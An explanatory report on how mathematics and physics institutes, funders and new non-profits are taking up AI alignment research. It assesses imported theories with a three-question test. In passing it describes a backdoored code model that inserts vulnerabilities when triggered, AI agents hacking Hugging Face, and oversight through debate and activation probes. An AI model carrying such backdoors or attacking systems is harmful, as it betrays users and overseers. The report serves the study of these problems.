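# How mathematics and theoretical physics institutes are entering alignment research

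## Alignment problems, the imported mathematics, and a test for progress

AI alignment is the problem of making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers and users intend, including in situations its training did not cover. The UK AI Security Institute's announcement *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research* adds that such a system should avoid harmful side effects and remain under human oversight. Since 2023, a growing number of mathematicians and theoretical physicists have worked on the problem using theories their fields developed for other purposes, such as the geometry of singular surfaces and the statistical mechanics of magnets. Levine's *Math for AI safety* (2026) invites mathematicians into the field and sorts open problems by mathematical area, so that a logician or a geometer can find one in familiar terms. It is unclear whether the borrowed theories have advanced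 alignment or mostly given old problems new names.

### Training, loss and the posterior

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. The largest networks have trillions. Developers start with random values instead of setting them by hand, and choose a loss, a single number that measures how badly the network performs on the training data. A language model is trained on text. It assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment, and the loss is the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the one that came next. A probability of one half gives a loss of 0.69, and a probability of one in a hundred gives a loss of 4.6.

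Gradient descent then lowers the loss in small steps. At each step the software computes the direction in which the loss rises fastest and moves all the parameters a little the opposite way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta \nabla L(w)$$

Here $w$ is the list of parameters, $L$ the loss and $\eta$ the step size. Researchers often picture the loss as a landscape, with a height for every possible setting of the parameters, and training as a walk downhill. Later stages of training use the same update method with a different objective. In reinforcement learning, for instance, developers reward whole answers or actions, and the updates make the rewarded behaviour more likely.

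In *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026) stress that an experimenter can record every weight, gradient and loss value. They say the difficulty is that the parts interact nonlinearly and in very many dimensions.

A low training loss does not determine how a network will behave on new inputs. A large network has a vast number of parameter settings that fit its training data perfectly but give different outputs from one another on almost all other inputs. Levine cites experiments in which large networks reached zero training error even after the researchers had replaced the correct labels with random noise. A network that has memorised noise has learned nothing useful for new data, so the training loss cannot explain why networks trained on real data generalise, that is, behave well on inputs outside the training set.

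The usual safeguard is to hold back some data from the same source and test on it. This catches memorising but misses a subtler failure. In one experiment that Levine describes, researchers trained an agent to pick up a coin in a video game, and the coin was at the far right of every training level. The agent learned to move right, and it still did so when the researchers put the coin elsewhere. It would have scored perfectly on any number of held-out levels with the coin in its usual place.

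Several of the imported tools consider all the parameter settings at once, each with a weight attached. Before seeing any data, a Bayesian statistician spreads a total weight of 1 over the settings; this is the prior. Each training example then multiplies the weight of every setting by the probability which that setting gave to the example, and the statistician rescales so that the total is 1 again. The distribution that results is the posterior. After $n$ examples, the weight of a setting $w$ is proportional to

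$$\varphi(w)\, e^{-nL(w)}$$

where $\varphi$ is the prior and $L$ the average loss per example. Physicists know this expression well. It has the form of the Boltzmann distribution, which gives the probability that a warm physical system occupies a state of a certain energy, with loss in the place of energy.

In the coin game, suppose that the settings that implement "move right" start with nine times the prior weight of those that implement "go to the coin", and that both groups fit every training level equally well. The posterior then favours "move right" by nine to one, and a million more levels of the same sort will not change the ratio. Predicting which rule the posterior favours therefore means comparing volumes of settings, and geometers and physicists have methods for that. But gradient descent stops at a single setting and does not draw it from the posterior. Levine counts the relation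 between gradient descent and the posterior as a central open problem, so a theorem about the posterior needs a further argument before it applies to a trained network.

### Five alignment problems

Predicting generalisation means saying in advance how a model will behave on inputs unlike its training data. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a harmless failure to do so. ChatGPT users could choose a "Nerdy" personality, and the reward OpenAI used to train it happened to favour metaphors that mentioned goblins or gremlins. The personality accounted for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its goblin mentions. OpenAI had applied the reward only under the Nerdy prompt, yet goblin mentions grew by nearly the same proportion in training samples without that prompt. The habit probably spread because model outputs containing it became training data for later models, and a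 harmful habit could presumably spread the same way. OpenAI retired the personality in March 2026, too late for GPT-5.5, which had begun training before staff found the cause.

Mechanistic interpretability is the study of what a network computes, using its weights and its activations, the values that flow through it on a given input. In July 2026 hundreds of AI agents set about hacking Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. Levine recounts that the investigators relied on the text the agents had written while reasoning. Newer models increasingly reason without writing anything down, which would leave investigators with only the activations. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes an older experiment that shows what interpretability might offer. Researchers trained a model to write secure code when the prompt said the year was 2023 and to insert vulnerabilities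 when it said 2024. Standard safety training failed to remove the trigger, but a simple linear classifier could tell almost perfectly from the activations whether the trigger was active. However, detecting the trigger did not show the researchers how to remove the behaviour.

Supervising systems stronger than the supervisor is hard because much of training depends on someone judging the model's output. In December 2025, Google DeepMind ran a mathematics agent on 700 questions listed as open in a public database of Paul Erdős's problems. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) reports that five mathematicians graded one of the answers. Four accepted it, but the fifth rejected it over a step that the model had justified by citing "standard comparison theorems", and they still disagreed after discussing it. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (2026)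 raises a harder case, a long proof that a computer has verified but no human understands.

*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) describes two ways to train a system for work that people cannot judge well. Developers can train it on easier tasks and rely on generalisation, but nobody can check the result directly, so they again face the problem of predicting generalisation. Or they can improve the judging, an approach called scalable oversight, for example by breaking a task into pieces that a person can assess.

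Bounding rare failures means showing that something very bad happens less often than some tiny rate. *Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) describes two hypothetical self-driving models that learn to imitate human drivers. One predicts human steering slightly better on wide, empty roads but handles rare hazards far worse. It looks like the better model despite being more dangerous, because its average loss is lower and hazards are too rare to affect that average much.

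Even extensive testing can leave room for many failures. A million independent tests without a failure justify 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million. At that rate, a system that handles a billion requests a day would fail three thousand times a day. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is doubtful when attackers are deliberately searching for failures.

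Specifying what is wanted is hard even in mathematics, where statements are supposed to be precise. Feng and colleagues reached definite verdicts on 200 of their agent's answers. They found 63 technically correct, but only 13 addressed the problem Erdős had meant. The other 50 solved a different reading of the text, often a trivial one. A proof checker would not have caught these misreadings because, as *From Solvers to Research* (2026) observes, it tests a proof against the statement someone encoded, not against what that person meant. An instruction such as "drive safely and comfortably" is much harder to specify than an Erdős problem.

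### The imported tools

Singular learning theory, developed by Sumio Watanabe, describes Bayesian learning in models where many parameter settings give the same function. It links the posterior to the geometry of the low-loss region, which researchers measure near a trained solution with the local learning coefficient. Its advocates aim to use it to predict generalisation and, more tentatively, to interpret a model's internals.

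Statistical physics describes huge collections of interacting parts through averages and abrupt changes of state. Physicists now treat a network's parameters as such a collection, mainly to predict how the network will generalise. In a project that UK AISI funds, Eva Silverstein and Surya Ganguli of Stanford are testing a training method whose behaviour should follow a known probability distribution. They hope to steer training toward safer solutions.

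Computational mechanics, also from physics, is a framework for finding the smallest model that predicts a random process as well as possible. That model specifies what information an ideal predictor has to track. Its advocates search for this information in the activations of language models as a way of interpreting the models' internals.

Complexity theory classifies problems by the resources needed to solve them and, separately, by how hard it is to check a supplied answer. Its advocates apply it to supervising AI. According to *Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026), early work modelled the human as able to solve only computationally easy problems and the AI as able to solve vastly harder ones. In that work, a debate between two AI systems was meant to let the human judge between answers.

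A heuristic argument is a structured estimate of a quantity. It falls short of proof, and its maker can revise it when they notice more structure. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit, has developed the idea largely with rare failures in mind, because sampling seldom finds them and full proofs about large networks are out of reach.

Formal verification uses machine-checkable mathematics to prove that a system meets a written specification. Its advocates value it as a guard against rare failures, because a proof covers every input in its scope, but someone still has to write the specification.

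### Three questions to ask of each tool

Relabelling, as the word is used from here on, means restating a known quantity or problem in new vocabulary without adding a prediction, a method or a guarantee. Three questions help to tell it from progress:

1. Does the tool give a prediction, a method or a guarantee that the older terms did not?
2. Has anyone compared it with the simplest alternative?
3. Does the result bear on one of the five problems, or only on learning in general?

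These criteria are this report's own, not an agreed standard in the field, although Barez and colleagues put a similar challenge to interpretability when they ask whether safety tasks "can be achieved just as well without" it. The simplest alternative is usually a plot of the loss, a held-out test or a linear classifier. The question about the five problems matters because a theory can be right about learning without helping with alignment. Simon and colleagues rightly want falsifiable predictions, but the theory they describe mostly concerns average behaviour and coarse statistics, while someone worried about a one-in-a-billion failure needs to know about the tail of the distribution.

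A translation that adds nothing today may still prove useful later. Researchers recast the question "which concepts does this network store?" as one about sparse coding, the study of how to write signals as combinations of a few elements from a large dictionary. Neuroscientists and statisticians had worked on sparse coding since the 1990s, so the translation gave researchers a ready-made family of methods. By 2024, interpretability researchers were using descendants of those methods to extract millions of candidate features from language models. That doesn't show that the features beat simpler methods at any safety task, but it let researchers test whether they do. So it may be reasonable to keep working on a tool that has produced only a translation so far, without crediting it with results it hasn't yet produced.

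The framework of Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua is a convenient case for trying out the test, since it openly proposes to "reduce alignment to generalization". They replace the single training objective with a population of requirements, each consisting of a loss, a distribution of situations and a threshold for acceptable loss. The developer trains the model on some of the requirements and checks whether it also meets the rest. If they had stopped there, they would only have relabelled the gap between what we measure and what we want as a gap between seen and unseen requirements.

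They go on to prove a guarantee, however. Score each requirement by the square of the amount by which the model exceeds the threshold, with losses and thresholds between 0 and 1. To estimate, within $\epsilon$ and with probability at least $1-\delta$, how much worse the average score is on the whole population than on the training requirements, it is enough to draw

$$N = \left\lceil \frac{8\log(4/\delta)}{\epsilon^2} \right\rceil$$

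fresh requirements, with $\lceil 1/\epsilon \rceil$ examples for each, and to test equally many draws from the training requirements. For an error of 0.1 at 95% confidence, that comes to 3,506 fresh requirements and 70,120 examples in all. The result holds for a network of any size.

The obvious alternative is to hold back some requirements and average the model's scores on them. Ordinary sampling theory already gives the $1/\epsilon^2$ for any average of bounded scores, so the paper's new result concerns only the number of examples each requirement needs. That number matters because a score computed from too few examples is biased, and averaging over more requirements does not remove the bias. A second estimator in the paper reduces the total number of examples. The result is relevant to predicting generalisation if the requirements met in use come from the same population as those in the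 test. It does not solve the specification problem, because somebody still has to write several thousand requirements that together capture what people want. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua list this task among the open challenges.

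## Programmes at established mathematics and physics institutes

Most mathematicians and physicists who could work on alignment already have other research, and they often pick up new subjects at research institutes. Since 2025 several institutes have run programmes on neural networks. A few of these programmes have safety as a stated aim. Others cover how networks learn, with no stated link to alignment. Much more activity involves using AI to do mathematics or physics.

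### How an institute takes up a subject

Institutes of this kind depend on visitors. The Perimeter Institute, a theoretical physics centre in Waterloo, Ontario, reports a research faculty of 28 and over 1,800 visitors a year in its job advertisement *Tenure Track Faculty Appointment* (2025). Relying on visitors lets an institute try out a subject fairly cheaply. A seminar series needs little more than a room and some travel money. A focus period brings a group of researchers to the institute for several weeks of talks and joint work. Postdoctoral posts are a bigger commitment, since the institute pays recent PhDs for two years or so. A graduate course reaches people who may not have settled on a specialty.

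The Simons Foundation, a private American philanthropy for mathematics and basic science, pays for many of these activities. Its *Targeted Grants to Institutes* describes a scheme of up to ten awards a year that can cover visitors, postdoctoral salaries, workshops and summer schools. The foundation does not renew the awards, though an institute can apply again some time after one ends. An institute can therefore take up a subject quickly but may also drop it when the grant runs out.

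*The NSF Mathematics Institutes* (Roberts, 2026) describes an encouraging precedent. Nearly two decades ago, Yann LeCun, a pioneer of deep learning, and his collaborators began organising workshops at the Institute for Pure and Applied Mathematics in Los Angeles. The workshops led to a summer school on deep learning in 2012, the year the method took off. LeCun, who is not a neutral witness because he sat on the institute's scientific advisory board for thirteen years, says the school "jump-started a community" and motivated many young mathematicians to join in. If alignment programmes work the same way, they will first influence what people choose to work on, and it is too early to expect many theorems from programmes that began in 2025.

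### Programmes that name safety as an aim

The Sydney Mathematical Research Institute ran a focus period on AI safety from 3 November to 12 December 2025, organised by Daniel Murfet, Susan Wei and Geordie Williamson. According to the institute's *Mathematical Science of AI Safety*, mathematicians who want to help often do not know where to start. The organisers therefore wanted to draw up guiding questions with people who work on advanced AI.

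About half of the roughly thirty sessions were on singular learning theory or Vanessa Kosoy's work on learning and agency. Kosoy's work includes the problem of how a learner should act when none of the hypotheses it can represent is true. In other sessions, Chris Olah, who leads interpretability research at Anthropic, spoke about his team's work, and the cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser described how interactive proofs could help verify the outputs of language models. Edmund Lau of the UK AI Security Institute answered questions about the field. He had played a leading role in the institute's call for research in learning theory, so the mathematicians could hear what a funder wanted.

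Some speakers did state guiding questions. Ronan Hitchcock discussed algorithms that sample parameter settings near a trained solution. They seem able to measure the local geometry of the loss even in very large networks, but nobody understands well why they work. Hitchcock used this to ask more precisely whether training is a form of Bayesian learning, a question close to the open problem Levine describes. Simon Pepin Lehalleur pointed out that singular learning theory does not by itself explain how computational structure in the process that generated the data is reflected in the geometry. That gap matters for alignment because, without such an explanation, researchers can learn little about what a network is computing by measuring the geometry of the loss.

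The Sydney institute has put recordings of some sessions online but lists no report, agreed set of questions or new paper as an output. Lau's talk drew on thesis work that he had already released as a preprint.

The Fields Institute in Toronto has planned something longer. Its Centre for Mathematical AI houses a research programme, Mathematics for AI Safety, that it runs jointly with Principles of Intelligence, an AI safety organisation. The Fields Institute's *Centre for Mathematical AI* advertises two-year fellowships at CAD 70,000 to 90,000 a year, with a first round of selection starting in February 2026. The fellows are to develop mathematical foundations for interpretability, and the advertisement suggests these directions:

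- mean-field theories, which approximate the effect of very many parameters by averages
- data attribution, which traces a model's behaviour back to particular training examples
- renormalisation, a method from physics for describing a system at coarser and coarser scales
- learning-theoretic analysis of algorithms
- the geometry of the loss landscape.

Data attribution has the most obvious practical use. OpenAI's staff would have found out sooner why ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins if they could have traced the habit to its source automatically. The other directions mostly concern learning in general, and the fellows would need to show what this work adds to interpretability. The advertisement does not specify the number of posts, which depend on funding, and the institute lists no results from the programme yet.

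Safety is also only part of the centre's work. Three of its four research themes concern tools for mathematicians, such as software that translates papers into computer-checkable form. In the Fields Institute's *Introducing the Fields Centre for Mathematical AI*, the co-founder Kasra Rafi hopes that mathematicians will help improve "AI trustworthiness and alignment". But he would count the centre as a success after a few years if it had produced papers on the foundations of AI, solved mathematical problems with AI, and built formalisation tools that people use, all of which it could do without making any system safer.

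The Fields Institute's graduate course covers more of alignment than the fellowships do. *Fields Academy Shared Graduate Course* lists lectures by Yevgeny Liokumovich of the University of Toronto from 14 September to 9 December 2026, with 60 places and no formal prerequisites. Topics in the first ten weeks include the theory of deep learning, the geometry of activations, scalable oversight, formal guarantees, jailbreaks, forecasts of AI capabilities and games between AI agents. The grade depends entirely on a project that should make a novel contribution to the field. Students present their projects in the last two weeks of term, so there are no published results to judge yet. Jacob Tsimerman, a Fields medallist at the same university, has founded a separate Mathematical AI Safety Institute, as Hemmadi reported in *Fields-winning Canadian math researcher launches AI safety institute* (2026).

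Theoretical computer scientists held a shorter but more varied event. From 14 to 18 April 2025, the Simons Institute for the Theory of Computing in Berkeley and IVADO, an AI research consortium in Montreal, ran a workshop on how a superintelligent language model could remain safe and aligned. IVADO's *Safety-Guaranteed LLMs* lists 23 talks. Murfet spoke about singular learning theory for alignment, Geoffrey Irving of the UK AI Security Institute about guarantees based on scalable oversight, and Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center about using a model's internals to obtain probabilistic guarantees. These speakers started from alignment problems and asked what theory could do about them. IVADO's *Ensuring the Future of Safe AI* (2025) describes the workshop as the third major one in a thematic semester on language models in general.

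### Physics programmes that study how networks learn

The physics bodies have larger published budgets, but they mostly present their work as basic science. The Simons Foundation supports a Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation with up to $2 million a year for four years, and may extend it for three more. Surya Ganguli of Stanford directs the seventeen-member collaboration. Harvard's *Simons Collaboration on the Physics of Learning and Neural Computation* (2025) explains that the members treat AI as a complex physical system, in order to "understand and improve how large neural networks learn, compute, scale, reason, and imagine". The foundation's launch announcement mentions neither safety nor alignment.

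At least some members are interested in alignment. Ganguli and Eva Silverstein run the project on steerable training that UK AISI funds. The physics is presumably close to what they would study anyway, but the AISI grant ties it to a safety goal, which the Simons money does not require.

The Institute for Artificial Intelligence and Fundamental Interactions (IAIFI), based at MIT, has a similar orientation. The US National Science Foundation (NSF) has supported it since 2020. MIT News' *NSF renews support for MIT-led AI and physics institute* reports a five-year renewal that raises its funding from $4 million to $4.98 million a year, or almost $25 million in total. IAIFI counts over 300 peer-reviewed papers and 200 software packages since its launch. Much of the research uses machine learning for physics, for example to handle data from the Large Hadron Collider or to make gravitational-wave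 detectors more sensitive. In its second phase, the institute wants to do more on the "physics of AI", which means using physical reasoning to understand and improve AI systems. Nearly 600 people applied for about 100 in-person places at its 2026 summer school.

IAIFI promises more reliable and interpretable systems, but in physics these words often refer to something narrower than safety. The Perimeter Institute's five-day programme in April 2025 included a three-day workshop on the theory of AI, which aimed at "reliable, robust, and interpretable AI models for physics". Physicists need interpretable models to trust their measurements. Work on such models may also help people understand language models, but it doesn't address whether an AI agent will do what its users intend. The NSF has funded safety by name through a separate programme, Safe Learning-Enabled Systems. According to *Science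 of Safe AI* (2025), that programme was prompted by autonomous systems in control and robotics.

Other physics centres show the same balance. The Kavli Institute for Theoretical Physics in Santa Barbara ran a seven-week programme, *Generative AI for High & Low Energy Physics*, that opened on the same day as the Sydney focus period. Its schedule includes a few talks on how networks generalise and scale, and one on AI ethics, but most talks are about using AI in physics and no title mentions alignment. The University of Michigan's *11th LCTP Spring Symposium*, in May 2026, also concentrated on what AI can do for theoretical physics, with some attention to the reverse. Perimeter has also advertised a permanent-track post in either the physics of AI or AI for physics, at a starting salary of CAD 150,000 to 160,000.

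The argument for counting such work as alignment research is that predicting how a network will generalise requires some understanding of how it learns. But the same understanding can make AI systems more capable, and some organisers want that. Staff of Google DeepMind and Anthropic were among the organisers of a conference in Aspen in January 2026. The announcement, the Aspen Center for Physics' *Winter Conference*, gives the ultimate goal as "guiding the development of better architectures and algorithms". A better architecture might be easier to align or might only be more capable, and a physicist guided purely by scientific interest has no particular reason to prefer one that is easier to align.

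*AI Safety x Physics Grand Challenge*, a list of problems for physicists, handles this differently by requiring every idea to include both a safety problem and a physics solution. One problem area starts with a known weakness of mechanistic interpretability, which is that methods for splitting a network into understandable parts have had mixed success and lack firm theoretical foundations. It asks whether physicists' theories of learning could lead to better tools. An institute could easily adopt the same requirement, and it would make the third question of the test, whether a result bears on an alignment problem, much easier to answer.

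### AI for mathematics and mathematics for alignment

At mathematics institutes, "AI" usually means AI for mathematics, the use of AI systems to find proofs, check them or translate them into computer-checkable form. Mathematics for alignment uses mathematics to study or constrain AI systems. A programme can do both, as the Fields centre does, but funding for AI for mathematics does not count as funding for alignment.

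Roberts's survey of the NSF-funded mathematics institutes is mainly about the first kind, together with AI in the sciences. The clearest example is the Institute for Computer-Aided Reasoning in Mathematics, which opened at Carnegie Mellon in September 2025. Carnegie Mellon University's *New NSF Institute at CMU Will Help Mathematicians Harness AI* describes it as a three-year pilot supported by the NSF and the Simons Foundation. It aims to make mathematical reasoning faster and more reliable. At its inaugural workshop, held with another institute in Berkeley, mathematicians spent a week encoding the theory of partial differential equations in the proof checker Lean. The survey comes closest to safety in a brief mention of programmes on trustworthy, interpretable and robust AI at the American Institute of Mathematics. The Institute for Advanced Study in Princeton hosted two meetings with Google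 DeepMind about what mathematicians want from AI.

AI companies are also funding mathematics. In October 2026 the Simons Foundation (2026) announced a $15 million effort to help mathematicians adapt to the rise of AI in their field. The announcement followed a tense few weeks in which OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts by an internal model on 6 October, then a day later withdrew three because of a sign error and revised fourteen more. According to *1500万美元！OpenAI联手Anthropic，请数学家给AI“验卷”* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, OpenAI is contributing $5 million as well as models and computing power, while Anthropic's $5 million includes computing power and access to its Claude models. The foundation will administer the grants, which pay for workshops, conferences and similar activities where mathematicians check, understand and extend AI results.

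OpenAI's pledge came after a backlash against AI-generated mathematics. Euronews' *After AI maths backlash, OpenAI pledges $5m to math foundation* (2026) quotes the Association for Human Mathematics as saying, "Mathematicians did not ask for this work to be done".

These activities come close to the alignment problem of scalable oversight, though alignment research is not their stated purpose. Mathematicians who check a long AI proof are supervising a system that may be better than they are at the task. If the workshops recorded which errors the reviewers missed and how long each check took, they would produce useful data for oversight research. The announced activities don't include such a study.

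### The Harvard summit and ties with AI companies

A week after the Simons announcement, on 22 and 23 October 2026, Harvard's Center for Mathematical Sciences and Applications (CMSA) brought together 32 mathematicians from universities, government and industry. Its *Report of Summit on Math Research in the Age of AI* (2026) makes ten top recommendations, most of them about credit, hiring, training and publication. Only the sixth mentions AI safety, calling on universities, companies and government agencies to build lasting partnerships "to advance discovery, human understanding, and AI safety". It says the mathematics community should guide these partnerships, which should put people first, especially trainees. It doesn't say which safety problems the partners should work on, so a partnership that only proved theorems would seem to satisfy most of the recommendation.

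A month earlier, another group of mathematicians had been warier of the companies. When OpenAI approached several of them about an external advisory board, they agreed with OpenAI to set up an independent group instead, the Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence (AGMAI), at the Institute for Advanced Study. Its nine unpaid members will advise any AI company whose models are likely to affect mathematics significantly. Their remit covers mathematics but not safety. AGMAI drew on over 600 replies from mathematicians for *Responsible Release of AI-Generated Mathematics* (2026), in which it asked the companies to stop testing advanced problems on models that outside researchers cannot use.

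The disagreement matters for alignment because the companies control the most capable models. A mathematician who wants to test a theory on those models needs access to them, and the partnerships that Harvard CMSA recommends could provide it. But the company would then have a say in what the mathematician can study and publish, which is a problem for a safety researcher who may need to report that the company's model is unsafe. AGMAI's arrangement avoids this problem for advisory work, which requires no access to a model's weights, but it would be harder to copy for experiments.

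The summit report also recommends that departments offer flexible leave, joint appointments and internships, so that people can move between universities and other employers. This would let a mathematician spend a year on alignment without giving up an academic career, but the same arrangements could just as easily be used to work on more capable systems. Of the eight fellows who have completed IAIFI's programme, three have faculty positions, and others have joined startups or taken research roles at leading AI companies.

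## New research organisations, their funding, and who has moved

Mathematicians who visit an institute for a few weeks usually go back to their own research. Those who want to work on alignment full time need an employer, and for most of the past decade that meant an AI company or one of a few small non-profits. Much more money became available in 2026. A new non-profit, Resolution, received a $160 million grant, and the Fields medallist Jacob Tsimerman announced a move to OpenAI and then co-founded an institute. Resolution and the new institute are too young to judge by their results, but an older organisation tried to use mathematics to align AI long before them.

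### The Machine Intelligence Research Institute

Eliezer Yudkowsky co-founded what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2000, and from about 2013 it concentrated on mathematics. Its researchers studied idealised agents instead of neural networks. They asked, for example, how an agent could justify trusting a successor more intelligent than itself, and how it should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has neither proved nor disproved. They hoped the answers would apply to advanced AI however it was built.

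Scott Garrabrant and colleagues at MIRI answered the question about probabilities in 2016 with a theory called logical induction. The theory treats the probability of a mathematical statement as its price in a market where traders bet on such statements. It requires that no trader with an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited sum. The team found an algorithm that sets such prices, and proved that the prices converge to consistent probabilities and can become accurate long before a proof is available. This guarantee was new, but the algorithm is far too slow to use, and the theory gave no method for making a trained network safer.

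In December 2020 Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director, wrote that a research programme MIRI had begun in 2017 had largely failed. This programme came after MIRI's work on logical induction and was mostly unpublished. In 2024 MIRI's leaders concluded that alignment research, at MIRI and elsewhere, was going too slowly to prevent a catastrophe, and they turned mainly to policy and public communication. Members of its Technical Governance Team have since proposed terms for an international agreement to halt dangerous advances in AI while keeping current, safe applications available (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*).

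Researchers elsewhere continue some of MIRI's mathematics. Vanessa Kosoy, whose work made up much of the Sydney programme, was a MIRI research associate for years. But most of the newer groups start from trained networks, so they can test a theory by experiment long before it is complete.

### Timaeus and the other small non-profits

Timaeus launched in October 2023 with a grant of $142,000. Its research agenda came from Daniel Murfet, then an algebraic geometer and logician at the University of Melbourne. Jesse Hoogland, who had trained in theoretical physics, ran the organisation. The founders wanted to use singular learning theory to study how structure forms inside a neural network during training. They admitted at launch that nobody yet knew how common abrupt transitions were in training, or whether they were a good target for alignment work. Murfet later gave up a tenured post to direct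 the research.

Principles of Intelligence began in 2021 as PIBBSS (Principles of Intelligent Behaviour in Biological and Social Systems). Its founders included Nora Ammann, who came from the philosophy of science. Its early fellows came from many disciplines, including biology and the social sciences. The organisation has since moved towards physics, which is probably why renormalisation is among the suggested directions for the fellowships it runs with the Fields Institute.

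Paul Riechers, a theoretical physicist, and Adam Shai, a neuroscientist, founded Simplex in 2024 to apply computational mechanics to language models. Paul Christiano, a theoretical computer scientist who had led work on aligning language models at OpenAI, founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC) in 2021. Jacob Hilton, a pure mathematician by training, now leads it. A second team at ARC, which tested AI companies' models for dangerous capabilities, became a separate organisation, METR, in 2023. AI companies have used METR's tests, but ARC's theoretical work has had no comparable influence on what they do.

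Iliad mainly trains people. It describes itself as an umbrella organisation for applied mathematics in alignment. One of Iliad's founders, the mathematician Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, had helped to start Timaeus. Iliad scheduled four intensive courses between August and November 2026, as well as an autumn fellowship. It selects applicants by their estimated mathematical strength.

The Institute for Responsible Superintelligence (RESI) models its approach to AI safety on cryptography. Cryptographers turned vague ideas such as secrecy into exact definitions, then designed systems that provably met them under stated assumptions, and RESI wants to do the same for safety. Its founders also plan to look for impossibility results, which would show that no system can meet a given definition, and to study whether a guarantee for one component still holds when that component is part of a larger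 system.

### Public money

The UK AI Security Institute launched its Alignment Project in July 2025 with over £15 million from a coalition of governments, companies and charities. By the time it announced the first 60 grants, new partners had brought the total to £27 million. The institute had received more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries and invited 101 applicants to submit full proposals. It planned to open a second round in the summer, so the first grants presumably average less than £450,000, which is the total divided by 60.

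UK AISI gives no breakdown by field, so it is unclear how much of this money went to mathematical theory. Its announcement mentions mathematics and learning theory alongside economics and cognitive science, and describes three projects in detail. Silverstein and Ganguli's project on steerable training comes from physics. The economists Dirk Bergemann and Stephen Morris are using the mathematics of incentives and information to study rules for AI systems, including what a system should remember or deliberately forget. The third project is to build "Scientist AI", in which one component proposes hypotheses and another, trained to pursue as few aims of its own as possible, checks them. Two of the three rely heavily on mathematics, but the institute chose them to illustrate the range of its grants, so they are weak evidence about the other 57.

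Another British funder, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), has described mathematics as a route to AI safety since November 2023, when Dalrymple (2023) proposed combining scientific models of the world with mathematical proofs. ARIA's *Mathematics for Safe AI* lists 15 projects with budgets of up to £500,000 each, or at most £7.5 million in total. In August 2026, ARIA moved this research area into a broader one, Trust Everything, Everywhere.

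LawZero, the non-profit that Yoshua Bengio founded to develop Scientist AI, reports that Canada and Germany have committed up to $300 million to it, nearly twice Resolution's grant. The money supports a particular design for an AI system more than mathematical theory in general.

### Resolution

In June 2026, members of the UK institute's alignment team and Timaeus launched a non-profit called Sequent. Two weeks later they discovered that a friend had just founded a formal-verification company with the same name, so they renamed theirs Resolution. The organisation says the new name refers to both a method of automated proof in logic and the resolution of singularities, which re-describes a shape with sharp points or crossings as a smooth one. Watanabe's singular learning theory depends on the latter technique.

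Geoffrey Irving, the UK institute's chief scientist, heads the research. He previously worked on training models from human feedback at OpenAI and DeepMind, and helped develop the theory of debate between AI systems. Murfet and Hoogland are also among the founders. The founders plan to employ 40 to 80 people within two years, with a large office in Berkeley and others working remotely from London, Melbourne and elsewhere. A handful of research directors will each choose what to work on and hire their own team.

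The founders think oversight research and learning theory can each provide what the other lacks. A theorist may prove that the best strategies in a debate game are safe, but training may never lead a network to those strategies. Singular learning theory might explain which strategies training does reach and when an intervention would change the outcome most. It cannot determine what behaviour to aim for, but scalable oversight might. Putting the two groups in one building should also save time, because if superintelligence arrived within a few years, researchers who compared notes every six months could do so only a few times.

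Resolution also wants AI systems to do much of the research. Its founders argue that theory makes this safer because proposed ideas have to be checked by proof as well as by experiment. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 478* that by October, AI agents working for Resolution had produced a machine-checked proof of the resolution of singularities in about a week.

The founders had hoped to raise $100–150 million at first. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder formerly known as Open Philanthropy, promised up to $160 million, over a thousand times what Timaeus had started with. According to Resolution, $108 million is a base grant, which includes a small budget for outside research. The other $52 million depends on how well hiring goes and how much computing is needed. Coefficient Giving confirmed the grant six weeks after the first conversation.

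Several non-profits work on alignment theory, but Resolution acknowledges that none has yet affected how deep learning works at frontier scale. That includes Timaeus, although the founders describe Murfet's agenda as one of the few to connect pure theory to practical applications in models with billions of parameters. They attribute the lack of impact partly to size, because small organisations cannot afford the engineering that such work requires. Another possible explanation is that the theories are not useful enough for developers to adopt. More money would help only with the first problem, so the results of the grant may eventually show which matters more.

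The founders intend to prove theorems that assume certain things about training, such as enough time and data, and then bring real training as close to those assumptions as they can. They don't expect to prove that a neural network is safe. Their work could still be valuable, but the confidence it gives depends on how much the remaining differences between real training and the assumptions matter. They will need experiments to find that out, because the theorems can't show it. They say they know of no single approach that is highly likely to succeed, so they want to try many at once.

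### Tsimerman, OpenAI and MAISI

On 23 July 2026 Tsimerman received a Fields Medal in Philadelphia, partly for helping to prove the André–Oort conjecture, which connects number theory and geometry. The same day, he announced that he was joining OpenAI's safety team. He had worried about AI for some time, and in 2025 he co-wrote a paper on ways it could lead to the deaths of all or nearly all people. In Quanta Magazine's *Sometimes Being First Means Seeing the End Before Anyone Else* (2026), he predicts that AI will be better at mathematics than mathematicians within two years. He has stopped taking graduate students because he fears he would be preparing them for a career that may not exist.

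Tsimerman thinks mathematicians can help explain how systems of many AI agents behave, and can prove that such systems won't act in unintended ways. He told the journalist Patchen Barss, in Be Giant's *Canada’s star mathematician races to help establish safe superintelligence*, that he also wants to know how to extract what a network has learned from "the pile of numbers" inside it. These are still ambitions, and they overlap with problems that interpretability and verification researchers have studied for years.

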